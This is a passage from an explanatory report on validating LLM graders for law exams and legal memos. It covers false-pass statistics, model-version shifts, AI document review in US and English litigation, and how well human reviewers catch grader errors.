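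A grader can give the same wrong verdict on every run. Deng and colleagues ran their grader ten times on each answer and accepted a correct/incorrect verdict only if at least 95% of the runs agreed, which meant all ten. 85.6% of the answers met this threshold, and almost one in five of those verdicts was wrong. Pradhan and colleagues used a majority vote over ten runs to compare legal search systems at Bloomberg Law. A majority vote protects the comparison from chance variation but not from an error the model makes every time.

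Combining different models can help more, provided that they make different mistakes. *GPBam* cites research on German exam scripts in which pooling three models raised the weighted kappa with expert marks by up to 0.15 over the best single model. But *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) found that voting over repeated samples added little when the errors were correlated. Pooling also adds little when the rubric is faulty, because every model that follows it will make the same mistake on every script.

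The validation sample should include difficult answers, because a stability test on easy ones can miss much of a grader's inconsistency. In *Reliability without Validity*, 16 graders had an average test-retest reliability of 0.943 on an ordinary benchmark and 0.911 on a harder one. The median share of verdicts that changed when the two answers were presented in reverse order rose from 9% to 17%.

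### Comparison with blind expert grades

Probes and repeated runs can expose a bad grader, but only a comparison with experts can show how often it is right on real work. The experts should not know who or what wrote an answer, or what mark the LLM or another expert gave it. Nagl cites research in which second markers who had seen the first mark agreed with it more often, which would make human agreement look higher than it is.

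The test questions must also be new. Suppose a developer has 15 answers to each of 20 questions and tunes the prompt on ten answers per question. The developer can use the other five to test how the grader handles new answers to familiar questions, but may have fitted the prompt to those 20 questions. To find out whether the prompt works on next year's exam, the developer has to tune it on some questions and test it on others.

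For some answers, more than one grade is defensible. If experts are forced to choose one, the LLM grader that matches their choices most often may not be the best one. A March 2025 version of *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* reports that graders selected this way performed 34% worse than those selected by a method that allowed several correct ratings. Nagl, citing the conference version published later that year, gives the figure as up to 31%.

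The comparison with human graders needs to measure agreement on the mark as well as correlation. *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) tested 54 models as graders of answers to general and business questions. Thirty-six reached a correlation of at least 0.80 with the human average, but only 27 of those also agreed with individual raters about as well as the raters agreed with each other. The alternative annotator test serves a similar purpose for a small expert panel.

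Correcting a harsh grader's marks can make it pass more defective work. One of the harshest models in Sunkavalli's study, Amazon's Nova Lite, wrongly failed 56% of all essays at a pass mark of 600 and wrongly passed 1%. Sunkavalli then shifted its marks by the average difference between its marks and human marks on 100 essays. Wrong fails fell to 10% of all essays, but wrong passes rose to 16%. The correction more than halved total errors, but the uncorrected grader would still have been safer for a law firm that mainly wants to stop defective work, although it would have rejected most of the good work too.

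### How many defective answers the test needs

A test in which no defective answer passes does not prove that the false-pass rate is zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no false pass among n defective answers is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 / n

If a grader passes none of 60 defective answers, its true false-pass rate could still be as high as 5%. If it passes none of 300, the rate could be as high as 1%. A single false pass among the 300 raises that upper bound to about 1.6%.

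Only defective answers count towards n. If one memo in ten is defective, a firm would have to draw about 3,000 memos at random to find 300 defective ones, and experts would have to read all 3,000. Drozdov and colleagues tested their grader on 45 answers to legal research questions. Even if all 45 had been defective and the grader had caught every one, its false-pass rate could still have been above 6%.

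Building a test set that contains many defects is much cheaper, whether lawyers plant them or they come from past mistakes that reached clients or courts. These defects have to be subtle, because drafts by capable models and trained lawyers contain few blatant errors. Suppose a grader catches every blatant error but misses 30% of the subtle ones. In a test set of 270 blatant and 30 subtle defects, it will pass about nine, a false-pass rate of 3%. If 80% of the defects in real work are subtle, its false-pass rate on that work will be 24%.

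The total can also hide a weakness on one kind of defect. If the 300 answers cover ten kinds, such as missed deadlines, outdated authority and omitted exceptions, there are only 30 of each. Even if the grader wrongly passes none of those 30, its true false-pass rate for that kind could still be about 10%. The calculation also assumes that the cases are independent. Three hundred variants of ten questions provide less information than 300 separate questions, because a grader that misunderstands one question may get all 30 of its variants wrong.

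Subtle defects are also the ones experts disagree about most. A test limited to defects that all the experts recognise is easier than real work, but one that includes disputed defects will count some defensible verdicts as "false passes". It is best to report results for agreed and disputed defects separately. The test also needs many sound answers, including unusual ones, because otherwise a grader that rejects everything would appear perfect.

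### Correcting an overall pass rate

Once the error rates are known, they can improve an estimate of how much of a large body of work is sound. The observed pass rate combines sound answers that the grader rightly passes with defective ones that it wrongly passes:

observed rate = true rate × (1 − false-fail rate) + (1 − true rate) × false-pass rate

Solving for the true rate gives:

true rate = (observed rate − false-pass rate) / (1 − false-pass rate − false-fail rate)

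*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) notes that Rogan and Gladen published this classic formula in 1978 to estimate how common a condition is using an imperfect test.

Suppose a grader passes 650 of 1,000 memos. When tested against human verdicts, it had passed 20% of defective memos and failed 5% of sound ones. The estimated share of sound memos is (0.65 − 0.20) / (1 − 0.20 − 0.05) = 0.60, or about 600. The grader passed 570 of those, along with 80 of the 400 defective ones.

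The formula gives the firm a better estimate of the overall quality of its memos, but it does not identify the 80 defective ones. All 650 memos have the same "pass" label, although about one in eight is defective. A client who receives a defective memo is no better off because the firm has a better estimate.

The corrected estimate is also imprecise. If the error rates come from 100 defective and 100 sound memos, the interval formula in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* gives a 95% confidence interval of about 53% to 67%, which includes the uncorrected 65%. Even if the model graded an unlimited number of memos, the interval would only narrow to about 54% to 66%, because most of the uncertainty comes from the 200 human verdicts. The paper recommends a small pilot with about ten examples of each kind to find out whether adding defective examples or adding sound ones would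 narrow the interval more.

A grader's errors also affect acceptance limits. Suppose a buyer will accept a research tool only if at most 10% of its answers are defective, and the grader detects 60% of defective answers and wrongly flags 2% of sound ones. For a tool with exactly 10% defective answers, the grader would flag 0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.02 = 7.8% of answers, so the buyer should set the limit for flagged answers at 7.8%. A tool with 9% of its answers flagged would appear to meet the 10% limit, but about 12% of its answers would be defective. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) describes how to estimate such adjusted limits from a small set of human labels.

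The correction works only if the error rates used match the grader's error rates on the answers being graded. The formula's denominator is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that passes sound and defective answers equally often. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026), Mistral Large graded biology answers from two models, and the denominator was 0.38 for one model's answers and 0.09 for the other's. Correcting both models' scores with the error rates from one model's answers made the better model look worse, with apparent confidence.

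A small denominator also magnifies errors in the measured rates. If half of the work is sound, a two-point error in the false-pass rate shifts the estimate by about 1.3 points when the denominator is 0.75 and by about 10 points when it is 0.1.

*Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) likewise concludes that error rates measured on one system's output cannot generally be applied to another's, and recommends having humans audit a random sample. A firm therefore needs two test sets. The first, full of subtle defects, shows whether the grader is safe, but the grader's false-pass rate on this set will be higher than on ordinary work and would distort the formula. The second should be a random sample of the work the firm wants to measure, and the rates for the formula should come from it.

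### Retesting after a model change

Nagl warns that model updates have shifted grading severity by up to 133 of 1,000 points. The figure comes from Sunkavalli's study of Brazilian school essays, not legal grading. In that study, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the same essays 133 points lower on average than Sonnet 4.5. On the German scale of 0 to 18, a proportional shift would be about 2.4 points.

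| Change of model | Average shift in marks |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Amazon Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

Newer models were stricter in three cases and more lenient in two. Sunkavalli accessed all of them through one commercial platform, so changes in how the platform ran the models may have contributed to these differences. The provider also withdrew Sonnet 4 during the study, which shows that an organisation cannot always keep using the version it has tested.

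A change in a grader's severity is the easiest kind to repair. Zhang and Yang (2026) distinguish it from two other kinds of change in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, which used old and new versions of three open-weight models to grade machine-learning research proposals.

Adjusting the scale can correct the average if all marks move up or down together, as they mostly did with the new version of Qwen, but it cannot restore the order of the answers if that changes. The new version of Gemma was stricter than the old one on weak proposals and more lenient on strong ones. In that case, the organisation has to regrade the work or keep the old version.

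A new model version can also lose the ability to tell good work from bad. After an update from Mistral-Small 3.1 to 3.2, the model gave 93% of 300 proposals the same score. It still wrote specific comments on each proposal, so someone who read only the comments would not have noticed the problem. Zhang and Yang recommend not using such a grader. But the model could still tell strong computer code from weak, and rewording the prompt partly restored the spread of its scores.

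Zhang and Yang propose checking for all three problems with about 200 grading calls on a fixed set of examples, before the new version grades anything important. They set the thresholds after seeing some of their results, and they studied only a few model changes. The small set can also understate a shift. When GPT-5.5 replaced GPT-5.4, 12.5% of verdicts at the selection threshold changed in the set of 48 examples, compared with 33% in the larger pool. Drozdov and colleagues validated GPT-5.4 as a grader for legal research, so replacing it with GPT-5.5 could change many verdicts there too, although the shift was measured on research proposals, which are a different kind of text.

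Sunkavalli found that regrading just 20 fixed essays would detect four of the five shifts in the table at least 86% of the time. Detecting the smallest shift, 19 points, would take about 100 essays. These checks can show that the average mark has changed, but 20 essays are too few to establish that the false-pass rate is still below 1%. Standalone use therefore requires testing the new version on the full set of subtle defects again.

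Retesting is possible only if the organisation knows which version produced which grade. Nagl's final safeguard is to record the model version, the prompt, the rubric version and the quotations behind each grade. If someone finds a mistake in the rubric, the organisation can regrade every script it affected. *LegalScope* identified its grader by a general name, not a dated version, so a later run may not use the same model.

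### Steps that published legal graders have not completed

Nagl compares 19 published evaluations of automatic graders for legal answers. None comes close to completing the whole procedure, though some have completed parts of it. *BenGER* used blind reviewers and the alternative annotator test, and Al Zubaer and colleagues graded every script three times.

Tests with alternative solutions and follow-on errors are still missing. According to Nagl, nobody has tested whether one rubric produces a consistent standard across scripts and model versions, and there is no evidence that any rubric-based grader withstands manipulation.

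False passes have received little attention. Most of the 19 evaluations instead report measures of general agreement, such as correlations or kappa. One study of a grader for the Brazilian bar exam compared it with official marks on only three scripts, all of which had passed, so the study could not reveal any false passes. The Polish study by Karp and colleagues included no sound judgments, so it could not reveal false fails.

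The citation test by Liu and colleagues, which used planted errors, comes closest to the defect test that standalone use requires. Nagl found no study that validated an LLM for grading exams without an examiner when the results count towards a qualification.

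## Document review, where machine decisions are checked by sampling

In lawsuits, lawyers already let software make thousands of decisions that nobody checks one by one. Each side in a US lawsuit can ask the other for documents, such as all emails about a contract. The other side then searches its files and hands over the relevant documents, which lawyers call "responsive". There are often far too many files to read. In *Schulte v. LinkedIn*, an antitrust case in California, two people's files alone came to about 800 gigabytes, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Federal magistrate judge treats LinkedIn's Relativity aiR workflow as TAR*.

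A lawyer is still responsible for the result. Rule 26(g) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires counsel to certify that a reasonable inquiry supports the response, but it does not require them to read every document. This certification covers the whole process, including the choice of software and the checks on it.

Lawyers call the use of such software "technology-assisted review." In continuous active learning, a common older form, people label documents as relevant or irrelevant, and the program uses their labels to choose which ones they read next. The review stops when few relevant documents turn up, and nobody reads the rest. A generative tool works more like an LLM grader with a pass/fail scale. It compares each document with written instructions and returns a label, with reasons and citations.

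### Estimating what the review missed

*An Uncommon Task* (2022) explains that recall matters more than precision in document review because requests often ask for "all" documents of a certain kind. Missed documents lower recall, while irrelevant selections lower precision and mainly add to the cost of review.

Nobody knows how many relevant documents a large collection contains, so lawyers have to estimate recall. They often use an elusion test, in which a person reads a random sample of the discarded documents and counts the relevant ones. Suppose a review finds 14,000 relevant documents and discards 80,000 others. A sample of 1,500 discarded documents contains 15 relevant ones, or 1%, so the review missed about 800:

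recall = found / (found + missed) = 14,000 / (14,000 + 800) ≈ 95%

With 15 relevant documents in the sample, the 95% confidence interval for the share of relevant documents in the discarded pile is about 0.56% to 1.64%. The review may therefore have missed between 450 and 1,300 relevant documents, which puts recall between about 91% and 97%.

This interval accounts only for random sampling error. The calculation also assumes that all 14,000 documents are really relevant and that the review lost no other relevant documents. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, an article by a consultant who has advised plaintiffs in such disputes, illustrates the problem with a hypothetical collection of five million documents.

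| Documents | Number | Sample | Relevant in sample | Estimated relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers marked relevant | 250,000 | 500 | 450 | 225,000 |
| Reviewers marked irrelevant | 750,000 | 500 | 200 | 300,000 |
| Nobody read | 4,000,000 | 2,000 | 40 | 80,000 |

An elusion test samples only the last row and gives a recall of 250,000 / 330,000 = 76%. Sampling all three rows gives 225,000 / 605,000 = 37%, because the reviewers had rejected more relevant documents than they accepted. Real reviews show the same effect. ACEDS cites a 2024 study of 169,000 documents in which elusion tests overstated recall by 16 to 36 percentage points in five comparisons. In one comparison, the elusion test gave 94% and the fuller sample gave 65%.

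Lawyers also often run a keyword search before using the software, and an elusion test of the later stage cannot detect relevant documents that the search left out. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) calculates that if the search keeps 70% of the relevant documents, the software finds 80% of those, and human reviewers recognise 75% of the ones the software finds, overall recall is only 42%.

### The Redgrave study and its reanalysis

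In June 2026, the US law firm Redgrave published a comparison of two review methods, both built on software from the company Relativity. *Results Are In*, a post on Relativity's blog by Keeling, one of the researchers, summarises the comparison. The firm used 45,004 documents from a public archive on the opioid industry. A document was relevant only if it contained evidence that federal requirements were followed, violated or recklessly disregarded, so mentioning opioid sales was not enough.

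In the older workflow, continuous active learning selected documents for a team of 24 people to read. In the newer one, the generative tool Relativity aiR labelled every document according to a lawyer's instructions. An expert then read a random sample of 1,000 documents without knowing how either method had labelled them, and found 73 relevant ones.

| | Generative tool | Older workflow |
|---|---|---|
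| Relevant documents found, out of 73 | 64 | 47 |
| Recall (95% confidence interval) | 87.7% (77.9–94.2%) | 64.4% (52.3–75.3%) |
| Precision (95% confidence interval) | 28.6% (22.8–35.0%) | 39.2% (30.4–48.4%) |
| Human working time | 18 hours | 1,123 hours |

The generative tool found more of the relevant documents than the older workflow did, but it also selected more documents overall. The sample suggests it would have selected about 10,000 of the 45,004 documents, compared with about 5,400 for the older workflow.

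The older workflow's elusion test, the standard check, had reported 100% recall for a review that missed more than a third of the relevant material. The test sampled only documents that the software had never shown to the reviewers, and none of the sampled documents were relevant. Reviewers had read most of the missed documents and marked them irrelevant. Cameron therefore concludes in *Gen AI TAR* that lawyers have to validate people and software together.

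Cormack and Grossman (2026) reanalysed the data in *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery* and dispute that the generative tool was better. In the older workflow, a document counted as found only if the software selected it and a junior lawyer then agreed, whereas the generative tool's selections counted without a lawyer's agreement. When Cormack and Grossman applied the same rule to both, the generative tool's advantage disappeared.

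| Who makes the final decision | Recall of generative tool | Recall of older tool |
|---|---|---|
| Junior lawyers | 59.5% | 64% |
| The software | 88% | 97.2% |

The junior lawyers had rejected 34% of the documents that the expert considered relevant. If they make the final decisions, software cannot raise recall much above 66%. Adding their review to the generative tool's selections reduced recall from 88% to 59.5%. A human check of every selected document can therefore make a review less complete, although it also removes irrelevant documents.

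The older tool's 97.2% is less impressive than it looks because the software had put 34,409 documents, about three-quarters of the collection, in front of the reviewers. Handing over all of them would give a precision of only about 9%. Cormack and Grossman acknowledge that a court would probably consider the cost of using the tool this way disproportionate. Their better evidence is that another older method, which learned from the junior lawyers' labels on just 2,000 documents, roughly matched the generative tool. They developed that method themselves, so they are not neutral either.

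The recall figures also depend on whose judgment counts as correct. Cormack and Grossman measured the overlap between two reviewers, which is the number of documents both called relevant divided by the number that at least one did. The overlap between the expert and the junior lawyers was 0.32, within the range of 0.16 to 0.35 found between professional reviewers in earlier studies. Even when the same expert judged the same documents twice, the overlap was only 0.60 to 0.81. On a stricter setting, which ignored documents it considered marginal, the generative tool had an overlap of 0.42 with the expert, higher than that of the junior lawyers.

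The expert also changed some of his own labels after his blind review. He reexamined 151 documents that he had marked irrelevant and the tool had marked relevant, this time with access to the tool's reasons. He changed ten to relevant and, Cameron reports, six more to borderline. If the ten changes were right, he had originally missed at least 10 of 83 relevant documents, or 12%. But no second expert checked whether the changes were right or were mistakes prompted by the tool's reasons, and nobody retested the documents he had marked relevant.

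The study covers one legal dispute, one review team and one set of instructions, which Redgrave has not published. The results also may not carry over to less familiar cases, because opioid litigation has received so much press coverage. The evidence supports treating the generative tool as comparable to established methods on this task, and the tool took much less working time than the 24-person review.

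### How courts came to accept machine review

In 2012, *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe* became the first court ruling to approve the use of software to select documents. Judge Peck, then a federal magistrate judge, allowed it in suitable large cases if counsel followed a reasonable process with quality control. He looks back on the ruling in *Court greenlights generative AI for document review* (Peck, 2026). In *Rio Tinto v. Vale* (2015) and *Hyles v. City of New York* (2016), he treated the method as routine and left the choice to the party producing the documents.

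English courts followed in 2016. Mills, in *The Use of AI in Disclosure*, describes one case in which both sides agreed to use the software and another in which the court ordered it without such agreement. Judges have applied the same checks to older methods. Hunton Andrews Kurth's *Don't Be Afraid of the Known Unknown* (2018) describes a case from that year in which a US judge required an elusion test for an ordinary keyword search.

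Generative tools had no such approval at the start of 2026, according to Winston & Strawn's *Guardrails Before Greenlights* (2026). That changed with *Schulte v. LinkedIn*, in which LinkedIn planned to narrow its files with 25 keyword searches and let Relativity aiR make the final decisions on 204,444 documents, while people checked samples from each category. In an order signed on June 30, 2026, Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler treated the plan as a form of technology-assisted review and refused the plaintiffs' requests to restrict or expand it.

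Peck calls the order the first federal ruling to accept generative AI for final decisions on relevance. The order carries little weight as precedent because the plaintiffs had not challenged that part of the plan and it binds no other court. Beeler also refused to make LinkedIn disclose its elusion estimates and error rates, since the plaintiffs had not identified a specific deficiency in the documents produced. ComplexDiscovery points out that only the producing party holds the data needed to measure elusion.

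Opposing parties do better if they raise validation before the review starts. In April 2025, the court in *In re Insulin Pricing Litigation* rejected a defendant's plan to sample only the discarded documents. Exterro's *Court Clarifies Flexibility and Transparency in TAR Protocol Disputes* reports that the defendant had to sample the entire collection the software had processed, including documents people had reviewed.

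The parties in *James v. Cerebras Systems*, a copyright case against an AI company, agreed on much wider disclosure. Their protocol, which a California court adopted on July 7, 2026, requires a party using AI to reveal the model version and all its instructions, and to report any change within three business days. According to eDiscovery Today's *Comprehensive ESI Protocol Includes Hyperlinked Files, Generative AI and More* (2026), the party must also sample the discarded documents with a margin of error of two percentage points, which takes about 2,400 documents. The elusion rate must not exceed 3%.

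When relevant documents are rare, a review can meet that limit and still miss a large share of them. If 3% of 80,000 discarded documents are relevant, the review has missed 2,400. Recall is 85% if the review found 14,000 relevant documents, but 45% if it found only 2,000. Redgrave's older workflow had an elusion rate of about 3% when measured against the expert's labels, so a review with 64% recall could have met the Cerebras limit. A protocol that aims for completeness also needs a recall target.

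In December 2025, England's Competition Appeal Tribunal considered the use of language models in a claim against Meta on behalf of about 46.6 million Facebook users. Mills reports that the tribunal neither required nor prohibited their use. It did not consider such tools generally inappropriate if they supplement human review and people check them stringently, but it noted Meta's doubts about whether they could handle a case of that size. The tribunal's position is more cautious than the LinkedIn workflow, in which the tool made the final decision.

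### Why sampling works here and not for a single exam or brief

The most obvious reason for checking document review by sampling is volume. Redgrave's reviewers read about 30 to 40 documents an hour. At that pace, reading LinkedIn's 204,444 documents would take 5,000 to 7,000 hours, most of it spent on documents nobody needs. By contrast, checking an exam script or a brief takes a few hours at most, and the grade or filing may decide someone's career or case.

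The law also requires only a reasonable search. In *Dr Liza Lovdahl Gormsen v Meta Platforms, Inc. and Others* (2025), the Competition Appeal Tribunal says the factors include the number of documents, the cost of finding them and their likely significance, and warns against a "no stone unturned" approach. A party that misses 800 of 14,800 relevant documents may therefore have met its legal duty. However, a lawyer who files a brief with one invented case cannot defend it on the grounds that the other 19 cases are real.

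Sampling suits document review because errors can be counted and the obligation concerns the collection as a whole. An elusion test estimates how many relevant documents the review missed, and if there are too many, the party can change the instructions and run the review again. In exam grading, by contrast, the error rate on other scripts does not show whether a particular candidate's grade is right. Even in document review, counting missed documents is a simplification, because one missing email can matter more than 500 others.

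The opposing party provides a further check because it has an interest in finding mistakes. It can look for gaps in email threads, compare the documents with those from other sources and ask the court for more. The LinkedIn order makes this harder, but the opposing party still sees what was produced. LLM grading often has no opponent to check it. Candidates may appeal if they wrongly fail but have no reason to complain if they wrongly pass, and a client who receives a defective memo with a high score may not notice the defect until a deadline has passed.

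The evidence from document review also covers only yes-or-no labels. Cameron notes that the same software can write summaries and chronologies, which the Redgrave study did not test. Reviewers can use a sample to estimate how many relevant emails a tool missed, but they have no comparable answer key for checking whether a chronology describes events correctly.

### Privileged documents

Parties may withhold privileged documents, such as confidential legal advice, even if they are relevant. Releasing one is the serious mistake here, because a single document can reveal a party's strategy. Suppose 14,000 relevant documents include 300 privileged ones, and software catches 95% of them. The other 15 remain among the documents ready for release. A random sample of 1,500 documents from that group would have about an 18% chance of missing all 15. If the sample included one or two, reviewers would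 learn of the problem but would still have to find the rest.

Under the Cerebras protocol, a party that produces a privileged document does not thereby waive the privilege. However, the opponent's lawyers may already have read the document, and no order can undo that. The LinkedIn decision concerned relevance, and ComplexDiscovery sees nothing in it to suggest that separate privilege review will disappear. A low average error rate is therefore not enough to justify releasing potentially privileged documents without a lawyer's check. The lawyer might read only the documents that a tool flags or classifies with low confidence, an approach that researchers have simulated.

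## How well human reviewers catch a grader's mistakes

A human check removes only the errors that the reviewer notices. Suppose an LLM grader examines 1,000 legal memos, of which 100 are defective, and wrongly passes 20 of those. If a lawyer then reviews every memo and catches 60% of the wrong passes, eight defective memos still go out:

remaining false passes = defective memos × grader's false-pass rate × reviewer's miss rate = 100 × 0.20 × 0.40 = 8

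Reviewers' miss rate must be measured on work that the grader has already passed. The defects in such work are probably subtler than average, and the reviewer sees them next to a good grade. A lawyer who catches 90% of the defects in ordinary drafts may catch far fewer in this work.

Reviewers also introduce errors. If the grader passes 850 good memos and the lawyer wrongly rejects 4% of them, the firm holds back another 34 good memos. In the Redgrave document review, junior lawyers rejected about a third of the documents that an expert considered relevant.

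Nobody has measured how often human reviewers catch a grader's mistakes on law exams. According to Nagl, no study has shown whether law examiners correct a model's confidently wrong proposal. The closest evidence comes from studies of school examiners who re-marked scripts, judges who used risk scores, and people outside law who reviewed machine suggestions.

### Automation bias and anchoring

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's proposal without enough scrutiny. Anchoring is the tendency to keep an estimate close to a number one has already seen. That number can come from a person or a machine, and it can affect even a reviewer who reads carefully.

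Legal studies have not measured the two effects separately for machine-proposed grades, but a study in pathology shows how to do so. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), participants estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, both on their own and with an AI prediction. The researchers counted a case as automation bias if the participant's own estimate was on the correct side of a 25% threshold but both the prediction and the assisted estimate were on the wrong side. They measured anchoring by how far the participant moved towards the prediction:

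shift = |final estimate − own estimate| / (|final estimate − AI prediction| + |final estimate − own estimate|)

The same measures would work for a German law exam. Suppose an examiner working alone would correctly give a script 3 points, a fail. The model proposes 8, and the examiner settles on 6, moving 60% of the way to the proposal (3 / (2 + 3) = 0.6). This is also automation bias, because the script now passes. A move from 9 to 11 points would show anchoring, but the script would pass either way.

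### Re-marking with and without the first mark

In *Agreement between outcomes from different double marking models*, Vidal Rodeiro (2007) tested how seeing the original mark affects experienced examiners. The study used scripts from English and Classical Greek exams for the GCSE, a school qualification in England. In each subject, two examiners re-marked the same 200 scripts. Each examiner saw the original marks and comments on 100 scripts, and the other examiner saw them on the remaining 100.

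| Classical Greek, 60 marks available | Original marks hidden | Original marks visible |
|---|---|---|
| Same mark as the original | 17% | 50% |
| Within one mark | 45% | 87% |
| Average difference | 1.97 marks | 0.67 marks |
| Scripts more than six marks apart | 5 of 200 | 0 of 200 |

Vidal Rodeiro suggests that the examiners may have been unable to ignore the earlier mark, or that the original comments may have alerted them to merits and faults they would otherwise have overlooked.

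The English results suggest that anchoring played a large part. When marking blind, the examiners gave an average of 3.2 marks out of 40 more than the original markers, but only about 0.7 more when they could see the original marks. Comments might explain why an answer deserved its mark, but they are a less obvious reason for examiners to become so much less generous overall. If an LLM grader is consistently too lenient, reviewers who see its marks might keep much of that leniency.

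Other studies found the same pattern. In *Removing the marks from examination scripts before remarking them* (Murphy, 1979), two senior examiners re-marked 200 scripts, half of which still carried the original marks. Hiding the marks made a considerable difference to agreement. *Are Moderators Moderate?* (Garry, McCool and O'Neill) found that moderators of politics exams changed the first marker's grade by less than the difference between two independent markers' grades. None of these experiments involved law exams or marks proposed by a model. Examiners might trust a model less than a colleague, or more if it supplies fluent reasons for every mark.

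### Judges and lawyers who review machine output

Judges are susceptible to anchoring. Thomson Reuters' *Invisible judgments* cites a study of 167 US federal magistrate judges in which anchoring and framing influenced decisions. But a review of research on judges and algorithms, *Man and machine* (2026), finds no evidence that judges rely too much on risk scores, which estimate whether a defendant will reoffend or miss a court date.

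The best evidence in that review is a randomised trial of 1,891 cases, in which judges received a risk tool's recommendations in only some cases. They followed 70% of the recommendations, but they would have made many of the same decisions without the tool, so this figure does not measure its influence. Their error rates with and without the tool did not differ significantly. In Virginia, the effect of a sentencing tool's recommendations declined over time.

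Judges who often disagree with the tool are not necessarily correcting its mistakes. In a study of 62 judges that the review describes, some outperformed the algorithm when they overrode it, while others gave weight to facts that predicted little, such as an out-of-state address. A risk score also covers only one aspect of a judge's decision, so a judge may have good reasons to depart from it. An LLM grader instead proposes an answer, with reasons, to the same question the examiner has to decide.

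Human review has also failed in the courts. According to the R Street Institute, federal judges in Mississippi and New Jersey had to withdraw rulings after litigants pointed out invented quotations, invented allegations and misstated case outcomes. These incidents show that AI errors can get past review in a judge's chambers, but not how often, since nobody counts the errors that judges catch before publication.

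Encountering AI errors may make people more careful. In a survey of 380 law students reported in *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026), those who had repeatedly come across invented citations rated how often they checked AI output at 4.2 out of 5, compared with 2.8 for those who never had. But students who check more are also more likely to find invented citations, so the causation may run the other way. The survey also did not test whether students caught planted errors.

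Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, asked 7,651 participants in two experiments to evaluate decisions on sentencing, bail and arbitration. Participants considered decisions by an algorithm less fair than decisions by a human judge. Even minimal human review of the algorithm's recommendation closed this gap, though only partly in some groups. An institution could therefore gain public acceptance for its grades by adding a reviewer who catches almost none of the grader's mistakes.

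### Comparing review designs

| Design | Cost | Errors it can catch |
|---|---|---|
| A reviewer approves or changes a visible grade | A full reading, or very little if the reviewer reads only the grader's comments | Mainly errors obvious enough to overcome the anchor |
| A reviewer grades blind, then sees the model's grade | A full reading, plus time to resolve differences | Errors that lead to a noticeably different grade |
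| Two people grade independently, and a third settles large differences | Two full readings, plus adjudication | Also mistakes by one of the human graders |
| A reviewer checks the quotation behind each criterion | Depends on the number of criteria | Credit for missing or misread passages |

Showing reviewers the grade they are checking saves time only if they read less as a result. In Vidal Rodeiro's study, examiners marked five or six scripts an hour whether or not they could see the earlier marks. For a reviewer who reads the whole script anyway, hiding the grade until the end therefore adds little time and keeps it from influencing the first assessment.

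Nagl recommends that law examiners grade the work themselves before seeing the model's grade. This saves them no reading, so the model serves only as a second opinion. Examiners can still defer to the model once they see its grade, so the system should record both original grades and the reason for any change.

Independent double grading also protects against the reviewer's own mistakes. By the formula for averaging raters, adding a second professor would raise the reliability of one of the 17 law professors in the 1968 study from 0.58 to about 0.73. The benefit appears smaller in modern school exams. *Review of Double Marking Research* (2014), from England's exams regulator Ofqual, describes an analysis of more than 512,000 marks in which a second marker improved reliability only slightly. Ofqual estimates that double marking would roughly double the cost of examiners, and expects better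 questions and mark schemes to achieve more for less money. Law essays may benefit more from a second marker because they leave more room for disagreement.

The second marker has to work independently. The Qualifications and Curriculum Authority's *An investigation of targeted double marking for GCSE and GCE* found that double marking made fewer examiners more reliable when the second marker could see the first one's annotations. Some legal institutions are moving towards independent marking. According to Nagl, the new US bar exam, the NextGen, uses it with adjudication for written answers. In Germany, the Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung's *„Immunbooster“ für den Rechtsstaat* recommends that second markers of law exams not see the first mark.

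The number of scripts that need adjudication depends on how large a difference triggers it. In Classical Greek, 4% of the blind re-marked scripts differed from the original by more than six marks, and 17.5% by more than three. Adjudication would be more common if an LLM replaced one of two human markers in German law exams. *BenGER*'s main grader was off by an average of 2.7 points on the 18-point scale. If its errors follow a bell curve, a limit of two points would send more than half of the scripts to a third person. Adjudication also cannot help when both markers make the same mistake, because their grades agree.

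Checking quotations helps the reviewer find the relevant passages, but the reviewer still has to decide whether each one deserves the points. In the Thai refrigerator question, a grader could accurately quote the candidate's correct conclusion, and the reviewer would have to notice without help from a quotation that the decisive exception is missing. The lawyers who reviewed contract answers statement by statement agreed with each other more often, but that study did not measure how many wrong machine verdicts they caught.

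All these designs can fail if correcting an error takes more effort than accepting it. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Bias in the Loop* with 2,784 US participants, who were not lawyers. Each participant checked ten suggested values for greenhouse gas emissions against tables in company reports. Some only had to flag wrong values, while others also had to enter the correct ones. The extra work made people more likely to accept wrong suggestions. Bonuses for accuracy had no consistent effect. Participants who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than those who favoured it.

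Grading software creates the same incentive to approve if it requires a written reason for every change but lets a reviewer approve a grade with one click. Requiring a short reason for approvals too would make the effort more equal, although Beck and colleagues did not test this.

### How escalation works

With escalation, people review only some of the cases. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, developed a method for choosing them, which they tested on pairwise comparisons of summaries and chatbot answers, not legal work. Adapted to a legal grader, it has four steps:

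1. The system calculates an uncertainty signal. A model's stated confidence is a poor one. In one test, GPT-4-turbo's confidence differed from its actual accuracy by about 22 percentage points on average. Jung and colleagues instead showed the model examples of verdicts by five different people, had it answer once in the manner of each, and treated disagreement among the five answers as uncertainty.
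2. The organisation sets a threshold using cases that people have already graded. It starts with a very strict threshold and lowers it for as long as it can be confident, on statistical grounds, that the error rate among accepted verdicts stays below a chosen limit.
3. The grader abstains whenever its confidence is below the threshold.
4. A person decides those cases. In the original method, stronger models try first.

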